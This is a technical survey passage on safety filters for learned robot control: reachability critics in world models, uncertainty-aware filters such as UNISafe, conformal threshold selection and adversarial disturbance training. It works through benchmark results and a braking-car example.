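The image-based critic was nearly as accurate overall as the critic trained on true states, and it made fewer false-safe errors. About 22% of all states were truly unsafe, and the image-based critic missed roughly 1 in 70 of them, compared with 1 in 20 for the other critic. But its safety policy still crashed more often, so a critic can recognise danger accurately without its policy choosing the best escape.

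Random steering also gave the world model examples of every action in many positions. This coverage matters because a critic whose world model was trained without right turns rated states as unsafe if escaping required one.

### Toppling blocks

The second test involved a failure that is harder to define by distance. A simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over, though it could touch, push and tilt them.

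In one recorded sequence of 28 steps, the classifier detected a failure only at the end, when the red blocks had fallen. The critic's score turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, so the critic had learned to recognise from images when a failure could no longer be avoided.

Nakamura and colleagues then ran a Dreamer policy from 50 starting positions, with and without a filter. The policy's reward already penalized toppling blocks. They also tested Srinivasan and colleagues' failure-probability critic at two risk thresholds. It was trained in the same world model with the same classifier.

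| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Failure-probability critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Failure-probability critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent Safety Filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Halving the failure-probability critic's threshold prevented only three more accidents in 50 runs, but it kept the robot from finishing in most of them. The Latent Safety Filter had fewer accidents and never kept the robot from finishing. It reduced the number of runs that ended with a fallen block from 18 to 10. However, the comparison includes only one setting of the filter's own threshold.

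### Keeping sweets in the bag

In the last test, a real robot arm had to avoid spilling any Skittles from an open bag. For this task, Nakamura and colleagues used a world model called DINO-WM. Its encoder is a pretrained image network that they left unchanged, and its transition model predicts the next encoding from the last three.

To get a task policy that would spill reliably, they trained one to imitate a person lifting the bag by its closed end, and sealed the opening during these demonstrations so that nothing fell out. With the bag open, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often losing about 85% of the bag's contents. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15, a reduction of 63.6%. In three of those four runs only one sweet fell out, and in the other the bag lost 24% of its contents.

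The filter did not hinder a better policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without it. When a person controlled the arm by hand, the filter blocked a sharp pull on the closed end, slowed sideways movements and did not interfere when the person held the bag by its open end. The run counts exclude attempts in which the robot missed the bag, so they don't show whether the filter made misses more common.

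### The real failures behind the imagined ones

The Skittles filter learned from 1,300 trajectories recorded on the real robot. In 1,000 of these the robot moved at random, in 150 a person picked up the bag without spilling, and in the other 150 a person spilled sweets on purpose. The lead author then spent about 2.5 hours labelling the recordings by hand, marking the frame where each failure began.

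A world model can turn 150 recorded spills into many more imagined ones. Every recorded moment can start many rollouts with different actions, so the critic can learn from lifts that nobody tried. But the imagined spills are variations on the recorded ones. If no bag tore in the recordings, the transition model has no examples from which to predict a tear, and the classifier has no label for one. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the filter protects only against outcomes the world model can predict, and that the world model therefore needs some unsafe data.

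Their tests with other bags show that the filter may not work when a new situation differs too much from the recordings. The filter still prevented spills from green and purple Skittles bags, and from a red one on a black tablecloth. It failed with the stiffer bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, although with the Classic bag it began to intervene before the spill. This is probably because the encoder gives similar-looking bags similar latent states, while the transition model has learned how only one kind of bag moves. UNISafe, a later system, addresses this weakness by treating the world model's uncertainty as a failure.

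Hand labelling also becomes laborious as the number of tasks grows. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could do the labelling instead. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, tested eleven such models on 500 images of a simulated robot arm, half of which showed the robot disturbing an object it had to avoid. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, classified 95.2% of the safe images correctly but detected only 56.4% of the failures. Two other models detected none. A classifier trained on such labels would learn to classify many failures as safe, and the critic would repeat those errors. Tabbara and colleagues used distances from the simulator to train their own critics.

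In *AnySafe* (2025), the user provides an image of what the robot should avoid instead of relying on a fixed set of failure labels. The filter counts latent states similar enough to that image as failures. During training, any image from the world model's recordings can serve as the failure image. This makes the constraint easier to change, but the user still has to know what the failure looks like.

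### Labels from a simulator

Two systems from 2026 get their failure labels from simulators. One of them, *Nightmare Dreamer* (Oseni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), adds a cost model to a Dreamer-style world model, so that it predicts safety violations as well as images and rewards. It trains two policies on trajectories generated by the world model. The control policy maximises reward, while the safe policy minimises predicted cost and otherwise imitates the control policy. Before each action, the world model predicts what would happen if the control policy continued. If the total predicted cost exceeds a budget, the safe policy acts instead.

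This check predicts whether the control policy will fail, but not whether the safe policy could still prevent the failure. Suppose the control policy drives the braking car towards the wall at a constant 20 m/s. A rollout of 15 steps of 0.1 s covers 30 m, so it first predicts a crash when the car is 30 m away, but the safe policy can no longer stop the car in time once it is within 33.3 m. A rollout of 17 steps covers 34 m, which gives just enough warning. A reachability critic does not depend on the length of this check in the same way, because its score already accounts for the best available response.

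The cost labels come from Safety Gymnasium, which assigns a cost of 1 for every step the agent spends outside a boundary. The agent explores this simulator during training, so it learns from violations it has actually committed. Oseni and colleagues report almost no cost by the end of training in tasks where a simulated point robot or car had to move in a circle without crossing a boundary. Their agent took 1 million steps in the simulator, compared with 10 million for methods without a model. They tested only these circle tasks, in which the type of boundary never changes.

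*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the idea to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its world model is a video generator with 14 billion parameters that predicts eight frames at a time from eight proposed actions. A much smaller network, the safety head, estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each of the eight steps.

To improve the policy, the system imagines 16 attempts at the same task and compares them. It scores the danger of each attempt by averaging its 16 highest contact probabilities, so that a brief collision still raises the score of a long, mostly safe attempt. Training then favours attempts that make more progress with less danger. The weight on danger rises whenever the average predicted danger exceeds 0.2 and falls otherwise. The system uses the safety head only to train the policy, and no filter checks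 the robot's actions afterwards.

The labels come from contact checks in SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of four tasks. For each group, the world model and the safety head learn from 750 trajectories with collisions and 750 without. Training in imagination then causes no more collisions in the simulator. Training a policy on one of these groups with SafeVLA, which has no world model, produced 4,282 unsafe trajectories.

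*SafeDojo* reports that the robot finished tasks without a collision in 53.25% of attempts when obstacles were placed as in training, compared with 45% for SafeVLA. When the obstacles were elsewhere along the robot's path, the rates were nearly equal, at 49.62% and 49.5%. The gain from imagined collisions was therefore largest where the obstacles resembled the recorded ones.

The results on real robot arms were better. In 50 attempts at five tasks, the robot succeeded without touching the obstacle 70% of the time, and SafeVLA came second with 36%. Adapting the system to the real robots took 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no real collisions. Simulated failures can thus replace real ones when a simulator reproduces the relevant hazard, which is easier for contact with a box than for spilling from a soft bag. The labels record only whether contact occurred, so they do not distinguish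 a light touch from a hard impact.

### Hazards missing from the latent state

Even correct labels help little if the latent state leaves out the hazard. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm had to hold a pan of wax on a hotplate and lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. An infrared camera supplied the failure labels. A filter that also received infrared images while running succeeded in all 20 trials, but one with only an ordinary camera failed in 85% of them, because melting wax gives few visible signs of its exact temperature.

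In a second task, the failure was visible but hard to foresee. The robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model put the probability of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor on the gripper, this happened only once. For the wax, Kim and colleagues found that using infrared images during training made the filter safer, though also more cautious, even when the robot had only an ordinary camera while running.

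An encoder can also discard a hazard that is plainly visible. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, studied a ball in a simulated maze with a randomly placed block. They trained the encoder to help predict future latent states and the actions between them, without reconstructing the images. This objective doesn't require the encoder to record a block that never moves.

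They then built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. A filter based on the world model's latent state did not distinguish the two scenes in any of the pairs. Any critic trained on those latent states would have the same problem, however many imagined failures it was trained on. With safety labels added to the world model's training, the filter still distinguished only 10% of the pairs.

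A separate encoder, trained only on safety labels, did much better. Its filter distinguished 86% of the pairs. When both filters were set to let through about 2% of dangerous actions, the separate encoder's filter blocked 16% of safe actions, while the filter on the original latent state blocked 30%. A planner steering the ball reached 72% of its goals with the separate encoder's filter, as many as without a filter, but only 39% with the filter on the original latent state. But this encoder needs many labelled failures. Mootz and colleagues trained it on 96,000 recorded actions, and about one in six actions in their data led to a collision.

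## Treating the model's own uncertainty as a failure

When a rollout goes beyond the training data, a world model still predicts a next state, and the prediction may look normal. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that must avoid two hazards, a circle and a rectangle. No car in the training data ever entered the rectangle. When the world model simulates a car driving into it, the car vanishes and reappears in a safe place.

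This happens because the model tends to produce latent states like those it was trained on, and none of those show a car inside the rectangle. A critic trained on this rollout learns that the rectangle is harmless. The error can also spread to the circle, the hazard that the training data does cover. A reachability critic scores each state by its best available action, so driving into the rectangle can look like a good way to escape the circle.

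Seo and colleagues' system, UNISafe, counts a step as a failure if a classifier recognises it as one or if the world model's prediction of its outcome is too uncertain.

### Earlier penalties for unfamiliar states

This idea comes from work on agents that learn to maximize reward from fixed recordings. Such an agent can exploit errors in its dynamics model to earn high predicted rewards, and it can't discover those errors by trying its plan in the real environment.

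*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) trains four networks on the recordings and measures the largest distance between any two of their predictions. If this distance exceeds a threshold, the simulation sends the agent to an extra state called HALT, where it stays and receives a penalty at every step. Thomas and colleagues later used the same kind of state to penalize crashes rather than uncertainty.

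Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy cannot score much higher in this pessimistic model than in reality, provided the model is accurate in the regions the detector marks as known. In their experiments, learning stayed stable with the trap, while an agent without it learned well at first but often got worse after a few hundred updates.

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) replaced the threshold with a gradual penalty. The agent receives r − λu, where r is the ordinary reward, u is the estimated model error and λ sets the size of the penalty. The agent can then take a few uncertain steps and return to familiar states, where MOReL would have ended the rollout. The guarantee requires u to be at least as large as the true error everywhere. In practice, MOPO estimates u from the variance that the networks predict, which may be smaller than the true error.

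Both designs are still in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the gradual penalty for real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a rollout at the first uncertain step but does not apply MOReL's large penalty.

With a gradual penalty, a large enough reward can make up for any amount of uncertainty. This may be acceptable for an agent that maximises total reward, but a safety constraint has to hold at every step. UNISafe therefore follows MOReL and uses an uncertainty threshold.

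### Adding uncertainty to the safety margin

UNISafe builds on the Latent Safety Filter, which trains a reachability critic inside a world model. It keeps the critic's equation and changes only the margin:

ℓ̃(z, u) = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

Here ℓ(z) is the failure classifier's score for the latent state z, and u is the uncertainty of the step that led there. The threshold ε is the highest uncertainty allowed, and κ is a positive scaling constant. With ε = 0.5 and κ = 1, a state that the classifier scores at +0.8 gets a margin of −0.4 if the step that led there had an uncertainty of 0.9.

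This corrects the teleporting car because a reachability critic scores a trajectory by its worst margin. The step into the rectangle is highly uncertain, so its margin is negative, and landing somewhere safe afterwards cannot raise the score. The critic also learns to avoid states from which every action leads to a known failure or an uncertain step.

While the robot is running, the safety policy now also takes over if the proposed action is too uncertain. If the safety policy's action is too uncertain as well, an extended version of the filter stops the robot so a person can step in. In a Jenga task, recolouring the target block did not trigger a stop, but larger changes to the scene did.

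### Separating missing knowledge from noise

To measure uncertainty, Seo and colleagues train five or ten small networks to predict the next latent state from the current one and an action. These networks are separate from the world model, which is too large to train many times. Like PROCO's networks, each predicts a bell curve whose width reflects randomness in the system.

The simplest measure of disagreement is the variance of the centres. But when outcomes are random, the networks may place their centres differently even after seeing plenty of data. Seo and colleagues use a measure called the Jensen–Rényi divergence, which takes the width into account:

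u = H(average of all the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

H is the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The first term is the total uncertainty and the second is the noise each network predicts, so the difference is the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between the networks. Seo and colleagues chose a form of entropy that has an exact formula for bell curves.

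Suppose two networks predict a car's next position, and the centres of their predictions are 0.5 m apart. If each prediction has a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the two curves hardly overlap and u is 0.69, almost the maximum for two networks. If each has a standard deviation of 1 m, the curves nearly coincide and u is only 0.03. The variance of the centres is the same in both cases.

The measure has to assess the state and action together, because the predicted state alone can be misleading, as with the teleported car, which ends up in an ordinary place. Seo and colleagues compared the options on a simulated car whose training data contained no failures. With a detector that checked only whether the latent state was typical, the critic rated 44% of unsafe states as safe. The share fell to 12% when the detector also included the action, and it was 5% with the disagreement measure.

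### Choosing the threshold with conformal prediction

The results also depend heavily on the threshold ε. In the same car test, raising it by 0.3 increased the share of unsafe states rated as safe from 5% to 56%, and lowering it by 0.3 increased the share of safe states rated as unsafe from 7% to 15%. Ideally, an engineer would tune ε on both familiar and unfamiliar steps, but the unfamiliar ones are by definition missing.

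*Conformal prediction* sets a threshold from familiar examples alone. The engineer holds back some recordings during training and gives each one a score. Seo and colleagues held back 30 trajectories for Jenga. If a new trajectory comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 31 possible ranks among them. The chance that it is no higher than the 28th-lowest of the 30 is therefore 28/31, so if ε is set at that score, about 90% of familiar trajectories will fall at or below it, whatever the distribution of the scores.

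The argument needs one score per trajectory because the steps within a trajectory depend on one another, so their ranks are not equally likely. If that score is the highest uncertainty in the trajectory, a single noisy estimate could raise the threshold and let unfamiliar steps through. For Jenga, Seo and colleagues instead used the uncertainty level that at most 10% of a trajectory's steps exceed.

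This guarantees a probability of at least 90% that a new familiar trajectory will have at least 90% of its steps below ε. In a 300-step trajectory, that still allows 30 false alarms.

The probability is also an average over possible sets of held-back recordings. With only 30 trajectories, about one set in 23 would give a threshold that fewer than 80% of new but familiar trajectories meet. The car's threshold used 500 trajectories, so this is much less likely.

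The guarantee limits only false alarms on familiar data. It doesn't limit how many unfamiliar steps go undetected or imply that predictions below ε are correct. It also doesn't cover steps chosen by the safety policy, because that policy acts differently from whoever made the recordings. Seo and colleagues describe it as an assurance about one component, not the whole filter.

### Learning a boundary without failures

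The car test shows that a critic can learn a hazard boundary from safe recordings alone. The car had to stay within 0.6 m of a centre line, and none of its 1,000 recorded trajectories left this strip. The critic correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones, and its safety policy kept the car safe in 97% of test runs.

Many boundaries are consistent with safe recordings alone, so UNISafe must also assume that whatever the recordings leave out is dangerous. This assumption was nearly true in this test. The high share of correctly classified safe states suggests that the recordings covered most of the safe region, so the edge of the data lay close to the real boundary.

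In a second test, the car had to avoid a circular obstacle. The data consisted of 1,000 expert trajectories that never entered a doomed state and a varying number of random ones, some of which crashed. The table shows the critics' balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on safe states and their accuracy on unsafe states.

| Random trajectories | Latent Safety Filter | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|
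| 0 | 50% | 84% |
| 10 | 79% | 93% |
| 50 | 84% | 93% |
| 100 | 75% | 92% |
| 500 | 97% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 97% |

Without random trajectories, the plain filter did no better than chance. With 500 of them, about 7% of the data showed failures, and UNISafe no longer had an advantage. Treating uncertainty as failure therefore helps most when real failures are scarce.

With 50 random trajectories, UNISafe reduced the share of unsafe states rated as safe from 30% to 5%. In 181 difficult starts, where the car was safe but heading for the obstacle, its safety policy avoided the obstacle 82% of the time, compared with 63% for the plain filter. Over all roughly 10,000 safe starts, however, the two were about equal, at 97% and 98%.

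### Plucking blocks and playing Jenga

In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The world model learned from 3,000 trajectories that included failures. Seo and colleagues then ran a task policy from 1,000 starting positions with different filters. The last three rows use UNISafe with other measures of uncertainty.

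| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Did not finish | Steps filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent Safety Filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained on successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Variance of the centres | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| Largest predicted noise | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% |
| How typical the step is | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |

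Seo and colleagues write that UNISafe has the lowest failure rate, which is true of the approach as a whole but not of the version they recommend. That version failed in 20% of runs, while a version that uses the variance of the centres failed in 18%. However, the variance version left 28% of runs unfinished, so the recommended version offers a better balance between avoiding failures and finishing runs.

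Compared with the plain filter, UNISafe reduced failures by 10 percentage points but raised successes by only 4. Most of the prevented failures became unfinished runs. This is an improvement if dropping a block does serious harm and a delay does little.

With a different task policy, trained to imitate safe demonstrations, the plain filter raised the failure rate from 44% to 51%, while UNISafe lowered it to 15%. But UNISafe also left 28% of these runs unfinished, compared with 4% without a filter.

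Seo and colleagues also tested a gradual penalty on the same task. They trained a policy on fixed recordings and subtracted half the disagreement score from its reward. The policy failed in 63% of runs. Adding UNISafe, trained on the same recordings, reduced failures to 26%, with 33% of runs unfinished. They report only one penalty size, so a larger one might have done better.

Two filters trained with general pessimism, similar to Bharadhwaj and colleagues' conservative critic, failed in 33% and 41% of runs. Lowering the scores of unfamiliar actions also shifts the score cut-off between safe and doomed states, so Seo and colleagues had to find a new one using held-out data.

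In the Jenga test, a real robot arm pulled blocks from a tower. The training data contained 480 successful attempts, 90 collapses and 150 trajectories in which the robot moved without touching the tower. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse, this time with a filter. The tower fell in 8% of replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the plain filter, even though the researchers had given the plain filter a stricter threshold to compensate for its overestimating safety.

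UNISafe intervened in only 19% of steps, so it did not keep the tower standing simply by blocking every movement. However, the test does not show how often the robot could still complete a move. The blocks were arranged as in training, apart from small shifts, and Seo and colleagues note that the filter cannot reliably protect a tower with an entirely different arrangement.

### Expanding the trusted region

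UNISafe's world model does not change after training, so any safe region missing from its data stays off limits. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, let the trusted region grow. Their algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, works with state variables such as positions and speeds instead of images, and it repeats three steps:

1. It trains seven dynamics networks on all the data collected so far. The trusted region consists of the states and actions for which their remaining uncertainty, after removing noise, is below a threshold.
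2. It trains a safety filter entirely inside the model. The filter has to avoid both failures and steps outside the trusted region.
3. It trains a task policy behind this filter, both in the model and in the environment. The 40,000 new environment steps join the data, so the next set of networks is certain about more states and actions.

In the second step, the filter earns a reward of 1 for every step that is both safe and trusted. On leaving this region it receives −1/(1 − γ), and the rollout ends. With γ = 0.99 the final penalty is −100. A rollout that lasts T steps before it fails has a total discounted reward of

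(1 − 2γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

This is −100 for an immediate failure and approaches +100 if the failure never happens. For the braking car, 23 steps from an unavoidable crash, it is about −59.

In each state, the filter draws a straight boundary through the space of possible actions and replaces any action on the wrong side with the nearest permitted one. In a car, this would mean setting a minimum braking force and letting the driver brake harder. Training also penalises boundaries that exclude more actions than necessary.

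Suppose the careful driver brakes at up to 4 m/s² in the logs, which puts the first trusted boundary at 50 m for a car travelling at 20 m/s. If the networks can also predict slightly harder braking, the next filter may allow it, and the new data will include it. At 4.5 m/s² the boundary moves to 44 m and at 5 m/s² to 40 m, closer to the true 33.3 m. The car never has to crash for the boundary to move, as long as the networks' uncertainty estimates are reliable.

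Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated robots. A cart had to carry an upright pole to a target near the end of its track, and a two-legged robot had to walk without falling over or jumping too high. The cart failed at most once in each of ten training runs. On both tasks, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than the three comparison methods. Among the safety methods, it earned the highest reward on the cart task and about the same as the best one on walking. A method without safety measures earned more on both tasks.

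These counts leave out the initial data. For the cart, Eisele and colleagues collected 30,000 steps with a balancing controller, adding noise to its actions and replacing every second action with a random one. For the walker, they used 4 million steps from a partly trained walking agent, the same number the algorithm would collect in 100 rounds. They gathered this data without safety constraints, so it may well include failures. The walking agent also had to be trained beforehand.

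The comparison is still fair in one respect, because the other methods also received this many steps before counting began. But the results show only that an agent can avoid failures once it has a good local model, not that it can learn one safely from the start. The walker needed so much data because its filter needs low uncertainty across large parts of a six-dimensional action space. Its trusted region also grew less than the cart's, and its performance levelled off.

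### Caution where the critic is uncertain

UNISafe and Dyna-SAuR measure how uncertain a model is about what will happen next. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the critic, without a dynamics model. It starts from Bharadhwaj and colleagues' critic, whose general pessimism can leave the policy with little guidance about which actions are safer.

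The Uncertain Safety Critic adjusts how much it overestimates cost for each sample. It estimates how strongly the sample would change the critic's parameters, and treats a strong influence as a sign of uncertainty. The more uncertain the critic is, the more it overestimates the cost, and it doubles the added amount if the predicted cost is above average.

The method also creates synthetic training targets. It picks the state-action pairs for which the critic's uncertainty is highest, finds similar pairs for which it is low, and interpolates between their costs. Limits on each update keep these targets from changing the critic too abruptly.

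Bethell and colleagues report about 40% fewer safety violations than an agent with no safety critic. In a task where a simulated car presses buttons, their method reduced the average cost from 9.50 to 6.01. Costs were slightly lower with an ordinary safety critic (5.96) and the conservative one (5.57), but the new method earned a higher reward, 6.38 compared with 5.12 and 5.48. On another task, Bethell and colleagues compared the critics' maps of danger with the true hazards. The slope of the map determines which way the policy moves, and the error in that slope was 0.10 for the new critic, 0.58 for the ordinary one and 1.95 for the conservative one.

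The agents in these experiments did commit violations, so the critic had real costs to interpolate between. If the data had a large gap, interpolation could introduce a generator artifact. Suppose the nearest confident examples for a car at 20 m/s are a safe one 50 m from the wall and a crash at the wall. A straight line between their costs reaches its midpoint at 25 m, but a crash is already unavoidable at 33 m.

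### When unfamiliar states are safe

All these methods treat missing knowledge as a sign of danger, but an unfamiliar state can be harmless. In the test with the circular obstacle, cars that avoided it could safely drive out of the recorded area, but UNISafe would have penalised them for leaving. Seo and colleagues therefore read the car's true position from the simulator and switched off the uncertainty penalty outside the area. A real robot with only a camera can't look up its true position, and an engineer would have to know in advance which unfamiliar places are safe.

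Even an accurate prediction can count as uncertain. Kidambi and colleagues point out that their detector marks a state as unknown whenever it cannot guarantee the model's accuracy, even if the model is right there. Eisele and colleagues measured this effect for the cart by comparing the models' one-step predictions with the simulator's for about 420,000 state-action pairs per model. Every prediction inside the trusted region had an error below 0.01, but the accurate region was considerably larger.

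As with PROCO's widened cost functions, the boundary also depends on who recorded the data. An uncertainty-based critic would put the boundary near 50 m given the careful driver's logs and closer to the wall given a bolder driver's, and this difference is a generator artifact.

### When a confident model is wrong

The opposite error is more dangerous. Networks trained on the same recordings can agree on a wrong prediction, and UNISafe then treats the step as familiar. Suppose every recording comes from a dry road and the car has no sensor for grip. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², all the networks will still predict 6 m/s². The critic puts the boundary at 33.3 m instead of 50 m, and UNISafe misses the error because the networks agree. The cart test could not expose this error because its model received every variable that determined the motion.

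Adding recordings from wet roads might not help. If half the roads are wet and the sensors cannot tell which, braking distances look random. Every network learns to predict the same wide range of outcomes, and UNISafe's measure subtracts this spread as noise. At 45 m and 20 m/s, the car stops with 11.7 m to spare on a dry road and overruns by 5 m on a wet one. UNISafe's critic averages over the two outcomes, so it could rate this state as safe. Seo and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses.

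## Disturbance agents trained to make a policy fail

An engineer can prepare for modelling errors that an ensemble misses, such as an unexpectedly wet road, by assuming that the real machine will behave worse than the simulated one. To apply this assumption, the engineer trains a *disturbance agent*, or adversary. This second policy disturbs the simulated machine and earns reward when the main agent does badly.

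### How robust adversarial reinforcement learning works

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard version of this idea, which researchers usually call RARL. It treats a modelling error as an extra force. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the difference acts as a force at the robot's feet that opposes its motion. A policy that copes with all forces up to a certain size should therefore also cope with errors in mass or friction that nobody listed in advance.

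Suppose the braking car's brakes apply a fixed force that slows the empty car at 6 m/s². If luggage adds 20% to the car's mass, the same force slows it at 5 m/s². A simulator that leaves out the luggage can still reproduce the longer stop by adding a forward push that cancels 1 m/s² of braking. The match isn't perfect, because the push would also speed up a coasting car, which luggage doesn't do.

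Nobody can try every possible sequence of forces, so Pinto and colleagues train the adversary to find harmful ones. At each time step, both agents observe the same state. The main agent chooses an action, the adversary chooses a force, and the simulator computes the next state from both. If the main agent receives a reward r, the adversary receives −r. Game theorists call such a game *zero-sum*. With μ for the main agent's policy, ν for the adversary's and R for the expected total reward, the goal is

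max over μ of min over ν of R(μ, ν)

In words, the agent should earn as much as possible against the adversary that hurts it most. Solving this exactly is too expensive for most robots, so RARL alternates between two phases:

1. It holds the adversary fixed, runs both agents in the simulator and updates the main agent to earn more. It does this several times.
2. It holds the main agent fixed and updates the adversary in the same way to make the main agent earn less.

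The adversary has to keep learning because the main agent could otherwise adapt to one fixed pattern of pushes.

The engineer decides where the adversary can push. Pinto and colleagues recommend targeting the robot's weak points, and note that an adversary in a simulator can have powers no real opponent has, such as suddenly changing the friction. The table lists the forces in their five tasks and the rewards of the best policies from ordinary training and from RARL, tested without any disturbance.

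| Simulated robot | Where the adversary pushes | Ordinary training | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balanced on a cart | Centre of the pole | 1000 | 1000 |
| Half-cheetah (two-legged runner) | Torso and both feet | 5093 | 5444 |
| Swimmer (three-link body) | Centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper (one-legged) | Foot | 3614 | 3590 |
| Walker (two-legged) | Both feet | 5418 | 5854 |

The adversary learned to push the pole further over when the cart stood still and the pole leaned. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go even faster to stay underneath. A push the other way would have been easier to counter, because the cart could have slowed down.

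Training can succeed or fail by luck, so Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starting points. On the four harder tasks, RARL policies earned more on average than ordinarily trained ones, although the best RARL policies for swimmer and hopper earned slightly less. The RARL policies also kept more of their reward when the researchers changed the robot's mass or the floor's friction after training.

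A later test found smaller gains under attack. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023) froze each finished policy and trained a new adversary against it, which is also a way to generate failures. On a normalised reward scale, RARL raised the hopper's score from 0.42 to 0.54 and the half-cheetah's from 0.16 to 0.19, but the walker's fell from 0.36 to 0.34.

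### What a critic can learn from the adversary

RARL trains a policy rather than a safety critic, but it also produces simulated trajectories of the agent struggling or failing, which are useful for training a critic. An adversary that keeps retraining can keep producing these failures even as the policy improves.

An adversary can also take the agent to states that a careful policy never visits. The careful driver at 20 m/s begins to brake 50 m from the wall at 4 m/s². If an adversary cancels this braking for one second, the car ends up 30 m from the wall, still at 20 m/s. This state is doomed, and the driver's own recordings contain no similar state.

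If the adversary stops pushing after this state, the rest of the trajectory follows the simulator's ordinary physics, and the crash is a correct example for the critic. Otherwise, the critic learns about a car with weaker brakes.

A car 37 m from the wall at 20 m/s can stop with 3.7 m to spare, but if an adversary removes 1 m/s² of braking throughout, it crashes after 30 steps of 0.1 s. With γ = 0.99, the failure-probability critic learns a score of 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74. If the adversary is active in only half of the episodes and the critic's input doesn't show which, the score is 0.37. The correct score on a dry road is zero. Other critics' scores don't depend on the mix of episodes because their equations include a worst-case force.

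The second mismatch is that RARL rewards the adversary for lowering the car's reward, not for causing failures. If the car's reward is its speed, the adversary can do well by pushing the car backwards, which makes the car safer by slowing it down and shortening its stopping distance. To train the adversary to cause crashes, the engineer has to include a large enough crash penalty in the car's reward.

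### The force budget sets the boundary

The adversary's *force budget*, the limit on its strength, determines how bad the sampled trajectories are. Earlier robust training methods selected the worst few per cent of trajectories to train on. Pinto and colleagues explain that in RARL, a larger budget has a similar effect to selecting a lower percentage, and a budget of zero gives ordinary training.

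For the car, the effect on the hazard boundary is easy to calculate. If full braking gives a and the adversary can remove b of it, the car needs a distance of

d = v² / 2(a − b)

The table gives the result at 20 m/s with a = 6 m/s².

| Braking removed | Braking left | Hazard boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 33.3 m |
| 1 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 40 m |
| 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 50 m |
| 3 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 66.7 m |
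| 5 m/s² | 1 m/s² | 200 m |
| 6 m/s² | 0 m/s² | None: every moving car crashes |

If a critic fits the failures perfectly, the disturbance budget determines its boundary. With a budget of 1 m/s², the critic wrongly labels distances between 33.3 and 40 m as unsafe on a dry road. On a wet road, where the car brakes at 4 m/s², it wrongly labels distances between 40 and 50 m as safe. The boundary is therefore an artifact of the generator unless the budget matches how much the real brakes vary.

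An adversary that uses its full budget of 6 m/s² leaves no trajectories in which a moving car stops in time. A critic could fit all of these trajectories by predicting failure whenever the car is moving. The critic trained on the careful driver made the opposite error and classified every state as safe.

The right budget has to come from measurements or judgement because the adversarial game can't determine it. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2025) uses flight data to set the budget. Its adversary alters six numbers that determine the aerodynamic forces and moments on a small simulated aircraft, and the budget limits how far each number can move and how much it can change in one time step.

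The limit on the rate of change also affects the boundary. If the car's loss of 1 m/s² builds up evenly over the first two seconds of braking, the boundary is 36.8 m instead of 40 m. But a critic whose only inputs are distance and speed can't distinguish between these cases, because neither input shows how far the loss has already built up.

Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, instead chose a round number for the adversary's limit. In their simulation of a car keeping or changing lanes, the adversary can alter the acceleration and steering by up to 20% of their maximum values. For the braking car, a 20% limit would put the boundary at 41.7 m.

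### When the adversary learns too fast

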